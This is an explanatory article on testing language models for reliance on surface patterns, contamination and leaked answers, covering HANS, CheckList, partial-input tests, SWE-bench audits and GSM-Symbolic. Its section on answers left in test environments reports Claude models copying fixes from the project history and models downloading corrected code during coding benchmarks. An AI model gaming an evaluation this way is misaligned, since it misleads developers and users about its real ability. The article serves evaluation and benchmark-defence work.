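# Testing Language Models for Reliance on Surface Patterns Before Release

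## What is a pattern-matching failure?

A pattern-matching failure is an error that a large language model makes when a question's resemblance to others in its training data leads it to a wrong answer. A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes text by doing this repeatedly. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and use the scores to help decide whether to release a model. A high score can mislead them because the model may have answered correctly by relying on the same resemblance that causes it to fail on other questions. Testers find these failures by changing a question in small, controlled ways and comparing the answers.

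Take an invented arithmetic problem in four versions:

- Original: "Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 6 pencils. She gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have now?"
- Reworded: "Omar came home with 4 boxes, 6 pencils in each. His sister took 5 of the pencils. What number did that leave him?"
- With an irrelevant sentence: the original, plus "2 of the boxes are blue" after the second sentence.
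- With one fact changed: the original, except that Maya's brother gives her 5 pencils.

The right answer is 19 for every version except the last, where it is 29. Four imaginary models might respond as follows. The model in the last column had three tries at each version.

| Version | Right answer | Recalls the answer | Follows a shortcut | Lacks the skill | Varies between tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
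| Original | 19 | 19 | 19 | 5 | 19, 18, 19 |
| Reworded | 19 | 15 | 19 | 5 | 19, 19, 20 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 19 | 19 | 17 | 5 | 18, 19, 19 |
| Fact changed | 29 | 19 | 19 | 15 | 29, 29, 28 |

The shortcut here is "multiply the first two numbers, then subtract every number that follows". It works on the original and the reworded problem, but it also subtracts the blue boxes, and it subtracts the brother's gift when it should add it. The pattern is informative because anyone who suspects the rule can predict both wrong answers in advance. By contrast, a model that makes an ordinary mistake, such as taking 4 times 6 to be 23, would answer 18, 18, 18 and 28. All four answers are wrong, but the blue boxes don't affect them, and the last is correctly ten higher because the gift changes direction. Four questions prove little, so a tester would want to see the same pattern across many such sets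 before concluding that the model uses a shortcut.

A *surface feature* is a property of the input, such as wording, names, format or sentence structure, that does not determine the right answer. A *shortcut* is a rule based on surface features that gives right answers on familiar data and wrong ones elsewhere. A *pattern-matching failure* is an error the model makes because it followed a shortcut on a question where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The four pencil problems form an *item family*, a set of test questions made by changing one original in controlled ways.

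The rewording and the blue boxes are *invariance tests*, in which the tester changes something irrelevant and checks that the answer stays right, as the GSM-Symbolic benchmark does with school arithmetic. Reversing the gift is a *sensitivity test*, in which the tester changes something relevant and checks that the answer changes to match. Testers need both kinds, because a program that always printed 19 would pass both invariance tests above but fail the sensitivity test.

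### Four explanations for a wrong answer

Recall depends on *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Contamination does not prove recall, since a model may have seen a question and still work out the answer. New questions expose pure recall but may not expose a shortcut, because a shortcut also works on new questions of the familiar type. For example, a model using the subtraction rule would get a perfect score on a thousand new pencil problems if somebody gave pencils away in every one.

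A model that lacks the skill fails even on the plainest version, which has no misleading surface features. The model in the table that adds boxes to pencils misinterprets "each", though it handles the direction of the gift correctly. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a tester can detect inconsistency only by repeating an identical question. Without repeats, a chance error on the blue-box version looks exactly like a shortcut. The explanations can also overlap, since a model may follow a shortcut on some tries and solve the problem properly on others.

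### From a horse to a test suite

Psychologists encountered this problem more than a century ago with Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that appeared to do sums by tapping a hoof. In an experiment Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans*, the horse's owner whispered one number in its ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans tapped the right total in 3 of 31 trials. The experimenters repeated each trial immediately, this time knowing the answer, and Hans got 29 of 31 right.

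Pfungst then looked for the cue. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Questioners were unknowingly jerking their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number. An earlier round with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because in about a third of the trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He was right in 72% of those uncertain trials, so anyone who counted them as "questioner hidden" would have concluded that he needed no visual signs. A control that only partly removes a cue can fail to reveal that the subject relies on it.

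Neural networks, which include language models, also learn unintended cues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their location. At least three rules fitted the training pictures (shape, location and the number of white pixels), and a test drawn from the same source could not have shown which one the network used. This problem is common because benchmark builders often draw their test questions from the same source as the training data. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*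 (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews how language models learn unintended cues.

The best-known demonstration for language is HANS, a test whose initials spell the horse's name. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which studied entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. The researchers suspected that models predicted entailment whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The standard training set encouraged this shortcut, with 2,158 examples that fitted it and 261 that contradicted it. They therefore built HANS from 30,000 sentence pairs, and a shortcut of this kind gives the right answer on only half of them.

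"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, including BERT, which was one of the strongest at the time and scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the answer was yes, but mostly scored below 10% when it was no. This is strong evidence that they relied on surface patterns, because a model that lacked the skill and guessed would score near 50%. People paid to take the test online also found HANS hard, but they did about equally well on both kinds of case, getting 75% of the yes cases and 77% of the no cases right.

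BERT's failure also does not seem to come from missing knowledge. It scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, although earlier research had found that it could tell the two apart. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training set had done too little to make BERT use this knowledge. Retraining with 30,000 HANS-like examples mostly fixed the problem. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the retraining, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose correct answer was yes, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that passives meant no.

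HANS covers one task and a few suspected rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general procedure, CheckList, adapted from software engineering. Engineers routinely test a program by checking its outputs for given inputs, without looking at its code. CheckList does this for language models with a grid. The rows list capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and the columns list three types of test: simple questions with known answers, invariance tests, and "directional expectation" tests (another name for sensitivity tests). The last two types compare a model's answers with each other, so they work even on text without labelled answers.

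Ribeiro and colleagues applied the grid to commercial services that rate text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another changed Google's rating in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" to a tweet made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. These systems are long obsolete, but researchers have continued to use the approach. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) applied a suite of shortcut tests to large language models, mainly on entailment, and still found shortcut behaviour, even when the prompt included a few worked examples.

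### Is matching the opposite of reasoning?

People often describe such failures by saying that a model "only matches patterns" and does not reason. Researchers disagree about whether that contrast makes sense, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported several of their views in July 2026. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to matching, though he does not deny that they work. A prominent study from Apple found that models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles past a certain difficulty. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed that result as the product of a training quirk in models now obsolete, and would rather discuss what models can do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants models to get right answers for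 the right reasons, because otherwise users cannot trust them on new problems.

Some of the evidence comes from Mitchell's own group. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, solved 76% of the puzzles when they were presented as text, and people solved 73% when they were presented as pictures. The researchers also collected the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the middle colour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead sorted the code numbers of the rarest colours and took the second smallest, which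 happened to give the right answer.

The comparison with people is loose because people never saw the code numbers that misled the models, and the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers. Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule 40% of the time but produced the right grid only 29% of the time. The team also ran a subset of puzzles three times, and a model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only slightly more than half of the cases, so it would be wrong to assume that a model has a single strategy for a given puzzle.

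Sceptics do not think high scores prove that a model is reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares a model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve a new problem in the same format. Others reply that reasoning may itself be pattern matching at a more abstract level. *Bongard Problems* (Hodges, 2026) points out that Douglas Hofstadter, writing about visual puzzles in 1979, placed pattern recognition near the core of intelligence. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) accepts that models learn from patterns but argues that word co-occurrence cannot explain how models follow unfamiliar rules.

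Human errors further complicate the contrast. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday situations. For example, if coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, does the coffee get warmer or colder? In one set of questions, 79% of people correctly chose colder, but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew. Some of these errors may reflect a reasonable assumption that the story mentioned the stove because it mattered. They were not due to carelessness, since a second group tended to repeat their errors when shown questions they had already got wrong. Models erred on many of the same items, and Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching.

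Much of the disagreement is about how abstract a "pattern" can be. If "giving away means subtracting" counts as one, then a model that matches it will solve all four pencil problems, and its answers will be the same whether we call the process matching or reasoning. An engineer can therefore run the tests without taking a side, because they require only the model's answers and the correct ones. Tal Linzen, a co-author of HANS, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, saying that the goal is a system that applies a procedure reliably, whatever one calls it. The dispute does matter when generalizing from test results. Passing a sample of tests would justify much broader confidence in a model that had learned a general procedure than in one that had learned what typical questions look like.

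Models that prove major theorems can still fail simple questions. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of questions that are easy for people (not the older, expert-level *Humanity's Last Exam*). Even the best models missed a few. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 missed about one in eight of Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday questions, although its score of 87% was well above the human average of 71%. How hard a question seems to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. Before release, the practical question is which inputs the model fails on and whether its users are likely to supply them.

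## Could the score have been earned without doing the task?

A model can earn a high score without doing the task if part of a question gives away the answer, if the answer was in its training data, or if the model finds the answer among its working files during the test. Testers should check for all three before varying the questions, because a comparison with variants is of little use if the model earned its original score in one of these ways.

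### Hiding part of the question

A *partial-input test* removes information needed for the task and checks whether the model still scores above chance. If a model can answer most questions on a reading test without the passage, its score on the full test is poor evidence that it understands what it reads.

Researchers studying entailment, the task HANS tests, used this check in 2018. Paid workers had built the main datasets by reading one sentence and writing others that it implied, contradicted or left undecided. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* suggested that these instructions led the workers into habits. For example, one worker read about a woman talking to two men on a loading dock and wrote that "at least three people" were there. Replacing details with a count is an easy way to write something that must be true, so such wording hints at the answer. The researchers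 trained a simple classifier, which registers only words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the workers' sentences alone. It labelled many more sentences correctly in each test set than it would have by always choosing the most common label.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of check on ten datasets, using programs that saw only one of the two sentences and so could not be judging entailment. It called for future dataset reports to include the check.

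A similar check for multiple-choice tests hides the question and shows only the choices. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Every model scored well above random guessing. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a grade-school science test, where guessing among four choices would get about 25%.

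Some of this success came from shortcuts. One ARC question asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the answer choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

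Models given only the answer choices often inferred the missing question. On ARC, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% when they answered wrongly. Reconstructing a science question from its answers takes some knowledge of science, so Balepur and colleagues argue that a high choices-only score does not by itself show that a benchmark is flawed. They could not rule out that the models had seen the questions before, and their analysis relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models chose.

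The point at which a model sees the answer choices also matters. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance only when the model did all its reasoning before seeing the choices. Testers can easily withhold the choices until the model has finished reasoning.

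Much of the recent work removes images instead. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on two sets of medical questions with pictures. Without the pictures, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one set and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the other. Much of the remaining score may be legitimate, since a written case history can be enough for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with pictures and 37.7% without, compared with 20% for random guessing.

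The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's score without pictures fell to 20%, while its score with pictures rose to 90.9%. Its earlier success without pictures had evidently depended on the original set of options, because it had either memorized the questions or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without pictures because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when the picture is missing, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

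### What counts as chance?

Partial-input scores are easy to misread when one answer is more common than the others. In *ModaLens* (2026), a model correctly answered 84.6% of 3,199 questions about medical images without seeing either the image or the accompanying written report. But the right answer to 2,707 of the questions was "yes", so a program that always printed "yes" would get the same score. The model's balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on "yes" and "no" questions, was 50%, as that program's would be. The more worrying result was that balanced accuracy was still only 47.9% when the model had the image but no report. With the report alone, it answered 91.3% of questions correctly, compared with 93.1% with both the report and the image.

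*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Mistral-Small-4-119B still gave 87% of the correct answers it had given with the real X-rays. With no image, it still gave 86% of them but answered "yes" less than 2% of the time, so most of its correct answers with the real X-rays must have been "no". When shown the cat, Gemma-4-26B responded 1,562 times with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

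Chance also affects a widely applicable measure in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. This ratio averaged 70–80% across four leading models and six benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still large for a test of vision.

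Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 generally did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Benchmark designers often use the first method to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some of those questions.

### What could a model learn from the test?

Hiding the image shows what a model can already answer without it, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the benchmark. To find out, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On private test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

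Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, offer a method for benchmarks that have no separate training questions. They split the test into parts, typically five, train a text-only model on all but one, and score it on the remaining part. They repeat this for each part, so every question is scored without the model having trained on it. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, training raised the text-only score by 17.9 points. Over half of its counting questions had the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another benchmark, books were the nearer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included them.

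Training made little difference on MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, even though GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without the images comes mostly from general knowledge. Designers can fix a lopsided set of answers by changing the questions, but they cannot easily remove a model's general knowledge.

One response is to delete the questions that models can answer without images. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models got right this way, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, with images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This is below chance, so the cleaned score cannot be a straightforward measure of visual ability. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions,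 so the filter removes many sound questions. It also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers recommend using the cleaned tests only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

Brown and colleagues used a better control, comparing their filter with random deletion. Their filter removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench and widened the gap between one trained model's scores with and without vision from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

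Results from one subject may not carry over to another. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. Without the images, commercial models scored 5.7 points lower on questions for physicians and 39.8 points lower on those for public health nurses. It also recorded whether the model answered each question correctly only with the image, only without it, both ways or neither. An overall drop can hide questions where the image misled the model, because they are offset by questions where it helped.

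Partial-input tests cannot detect a shortcut that uses the whole input. The rule that HANS exposed compares the words of two sentences, so a tester who hid one sentence would miss it. Removing a smaller part of the input can help. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) erased only the lesion, and nine comparison models still reported it in 38–54% of cases when asked about a specific finding.

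### Has the model seen the answers?

Contamination is harder to test for because nobody can remove a question from a model's memory. The most detailed public investigation is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before it was fixed, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the code works.

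OpenAI started with 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the description. For example, the tests for one task require a function called "get_annotation", which the description does not mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks. If the remaining tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16%.

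GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2.

To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's description, the original human-written fix and the tests.
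2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details of the task. It could change its approach after each reply, and could even write the opening words of the other model's answer.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared.
4. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away itself. Staff then reviewed the strong examples they published.

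All three models (GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced details of some tasks. Claude quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini, given little more than a task's ID, produced the corrected rule for valid usernames. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit does not show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

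Contamination raises scores more when the tests are faulty. A capable programmer can solve a fair task without having seen it, so memory adds little. But if the tests require a name that the task description doesn't give, someone who remembers the original fix has a large advantage. As models improve and solve nearly all the fair tasks, the remaining differences between their scores depend increasingly on the faulty ones. Memory therefore affects scores most among the top-ranked models, which developers watch most closely.

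### Screening answers for memorization

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a different kind of check in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's tests before release. This check examined the answers the model gave during the test rather than what it could recite. Another Claude model compared each fix with the original human fix and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that Mythos Preview had memorized it. Copied comments counted as evidence of memorization, but similarities that any competent solution would share did not. A simpler program also looked for long stretches of identical comments.

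Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the tasks that models might have memorized. If any attempt by any of the models it compared looked memorized, it dropped that task for all of them. It repeated this at every threshold from strict to lenient, since no single cut-off is obviously right. At its reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three coding benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On the full SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%.

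This is good evidence that copying does not explain most of the improvement, but it is weaker evidence about the 93.9% score itself. If the 82 or so tasks that OpenAI's engineers found faulty really were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. To score 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed roughly 50 of the faulty tasks. It may have remembered what the tests required or guessed correctly from each project's conventions, or some of the tasks may have been less faulty than the engineers thought. Comparing the model's answers with the original fixes may not reveal remembered details, because a model that remembers only a function's name can write the rest in its own way.

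The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may recall a text without having relied on it for its score. In one case, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview work out, build and test a solution before apparently remembering the original at the end. A filter would flag that answer even though the model had already solved the problem. Measuring the effect of memory directly would require comparing similar models trained with and without the questions, which is rarely practical for the largest models.

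Rewriting the questions is an alternative that takes fewer resources. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, in Mythos Preview's training data. Staff rewrote 100 items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions. A model that relied heavily on remembered answers should have scored lower, unless the new versions were easier (a later section explains how to judge such differences statistically). For MMMU-Pro, another image benchmark, Anthropic found many of the images in the training data but could not easily write equivalent questions, so it left the score out of the card.

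Anthropic also used a partial-input test to look for contamination. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, and Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. Without tools or a separate thinking phase, it still scored 24.0%. Some of those correct answers came at the end of long responses in which the model used what it knew to narrow down the possibilities. When Anthropic counted only responses of up to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 15.1% of answers were correct, which it considered a better upper limit on memorization. This limit is approximate because a longer response can also end in a remembered answer, and a search result might prompt the model to recall an answer that it would not recall from the question alone.

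### Answers left in the test environment

A model can score well without remembering the answer if it can look it up. Coding tests usually give the model a working copy of a project and let it run commands. In SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, these copies included the project's history of changes, which contained the later change that fixed the problem. The model could find the fix there and copy it.

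Datacurve, which makes a competing test, analysed this flaw in May 2026. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores*, Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. Copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied the fix about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result, but it published the records of the attempts so others can inspect them.

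In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) documented the same behaviour first-hand and also found models downloading the corrected code from the internet. CAIS hid the project history until grading and blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects, but warned that stronger models might find other ways round. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions for the older test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro because of the copying.

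A model might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it copied the answer. CAIS measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6, apparently with the leaks closed, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. Their setups differed, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign in it that the score falls sharply without the leaked answers. Testers can find out whether a model needed the answers only by closing the leak and running the test again. They should also read the commands the model ran, because someone who checks only the finished code could mistake copying for memory.

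### New, private and recent tests

Newly written questions avoid the problem of old answers in the training data. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's staff wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned. The graders check what the code does, not how the model wrote it, so remembering a particular fix also helps less. In *DeepSWE v1.1*, Datacurve reported that it had searched the projects for similar changes by others and found none as of 5 June. But it has published the dataset, so later models could train on it.

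Private tests stay useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Part of SWE-Bench Pro uses code that startups have never made public, according to Scale Labs, whose company built the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its February recommendation to use them. One test required two spaces where the instructions had shown one. Other tests were so limited that an incomplete fix could pass. The reviewers found these faults by reading the tasks, tests and original fixes, which outsiders cannot see in a private benchmark.

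A third option is to use tests that appear after a model's training data ends. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after the cut-off for Mythos Preview, so the model cannot have memorized the solutions. Anthropic reported a score of 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. However, the competition has only six problems, and two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no faults in 58 of the 60 solutions. The test also can't rule out memorization for models trained later, because their training data may include the solutions.

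A model can still use a shortcut to answer new questions, as the text-only model did with the private X-ray questions. Benchmark designers therefore need to run partial-input tests on a new benchmark before anyone relies on its scores.

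## Does the answer survive changes that should not matter?

Invariance tests, such as the reworded pencil problem, are simple in principle, but it is easy to write bad variants. If a careless rewording changes the question's meaning, the model's apparent failure is the tester's mistake. Building a sound test requires choosing a surface feature, generating variants, verifying them and comparing each one with its original.

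### Building an invariance test

Testers learn most when they choose which feature to vary based on a particular shortcut they suspect. The blue boxes in the pencil problem are useful because a model following the subtraction rule would give a specific wrong answer. Changing Maya's brother to a sister also shouldn't affect the answer, but it wouldn't show whether the model follows that rule.

Variants can come from a template, which is a question with blanks for the names and numbers. A program fills in the blanks and calculates the right answer to each variant. Rewording a question requires a writer, and researchers often use a language model. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini reword factual questions and maths problems. They discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because such a small change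 would hardly test the model.

The next step is to check that the rewording kept the meaning. A common method uses a program trained on entailment, the task behind HANS. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains why entailment must be checked in both directions. Suppose a rewording of the pencil problem leaves out the gift to Maya's brother. Everything in the shortened version follows from the original, so it passes a one-way check, but the answer is now 24. The reverse check catches the mistake, because the shortened version does not imply that Maya gave anything away. Faghih and colleagues required entailment in both directions and also had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the two questions asked for the same information.

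A two-way check cannot work when the tester adds a sentence, such as one saying that some boxes are blue, because the original problem does not imply it. The tester must instead confirm that the addition does not change the answer. People should check at least a sample of the variants. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a language model and human experts agreed 94% of the time about whether variants kept the original meaning. For *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), a certified professional checked every variant, and the best models still answered more than 90% of them correctly.

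Even careful checks miss some bad variants. When people compared about 1,250 of Faghih and colleagues' pairs, agreement was 92–98%, depending on the dataset. If each question had five rewordings and 4% of all rewordings were faulty, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty rewording.

The tester compares each variant with its own original, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. On GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, the small model Qwen3 4B got 90.8% of the original questions right. When Faghih and colleagues took the majority result across all wordings of each question, it got 90.7%. But the result changed for 5.7% of questions, with about as many improving as getting worse. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the originals right, but for 15% of questions it answered at least one wording correctly and at least one incorrectly. The researchers used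 settings that remove most of the randomness from models' answers, so chance probably explains little of these changes. Faulty rewordings may explain some of them, although stricter checks did not change the study's conclusions.

### Templates for school arithmetic

The best-known invariance test for language models is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. A template for the pencil problem might begin "[Name] buys [x] boxes of pencils. Each box holds [y] pencils", with the answer x × y − z, where z is the number given away. Each template also includes a range for each number and conditions that keep the problem sensible. Here, z must not exceed x × y. If Maya shared the pencils equally among her friends, the total would also have to divide evenly by the number of friends.

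Software checked that none of the original names or numbers remained in the template and that putting them back gave the original answer. The researchers then read ten random variants from each template. After the test, they re-examined any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

GSM-Symbolic generated 50 variants of each of 100 questions and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions as 50 parallel tests. It tested 25 models, from small downloadable ones to OpenAI's o1-preview, and gave each eight worked examples before every question. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the parallel tests were more than 12 points apart, and its average was 79.1%, compared with 87% on the original questions. Most models also did worse on the variants, though GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%.

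The team also changed names and numbers separately. When only the names changed, scores varied but stayed centred near the original. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more and spread them more widely, and changing both had the largest effect. One possible explanation is contamination, since a model that had memorized a question would lose its advantage when the numbers changed.

But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because Gemma 2 9B got 98.3% of its calculations right on the variants, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. However, this small difference adds up over several steps. If each solution takes four calculations, it would cause about two extra wrong answers per hundred, a quarter of Gemma's eight-point drop. The drop itself is also in dispute for many models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*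 (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found a statistically significant change in only 8 of 20 models and showed that the variants used larger numbers.

### One irrelevant clause

The study's most striking result came from adding a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

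Every model did worse on these questions. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0%, the source of the study's widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" (in percentage points). GPT-4o fell from 95.2% to 63.1% and o1-preview from 94.9% to 77.4%. Greater length or difficulty cannot easily explain o1-preview's drop, because it scored 95.4% when the researchers added one clause that did affect the answer and 94.0% when they added two.

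Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to help the models by replacing the eight worked examples with eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant clause. Several models did no better, although some weaker ones improved a lot. They hypothesized that current models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data.

Errors like 185 are good evidence of a narrower claim, that models often turn any number they see into a step of the calculation. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested this more carefully. Apple never released its irrelevant-clause questions, so they built their own, along with two sets of controls. Llama 3.3 70B's scores show the effect of each ingredient:

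| Added clause | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Neutral, without numbers | 94.1% |
| Neutral, with the same numbers as the misleading clause | 89.8% |
| Misleading | 78.0% |

The extra length therefore lowered the score by about one point, the stray numbers by about four more and the appearance of relevance by about twelve more. The model gave roughly 1,100 wrong answers to the misleading questions, and in at least 720 of them its working used a number found only in the irrelevant clause. Qu and Gomes also examined the model's internal processing and concluded that the clause disrupts one stage, the choice of operations. They see this as a local fault rather than a general breakdown of reasoning.

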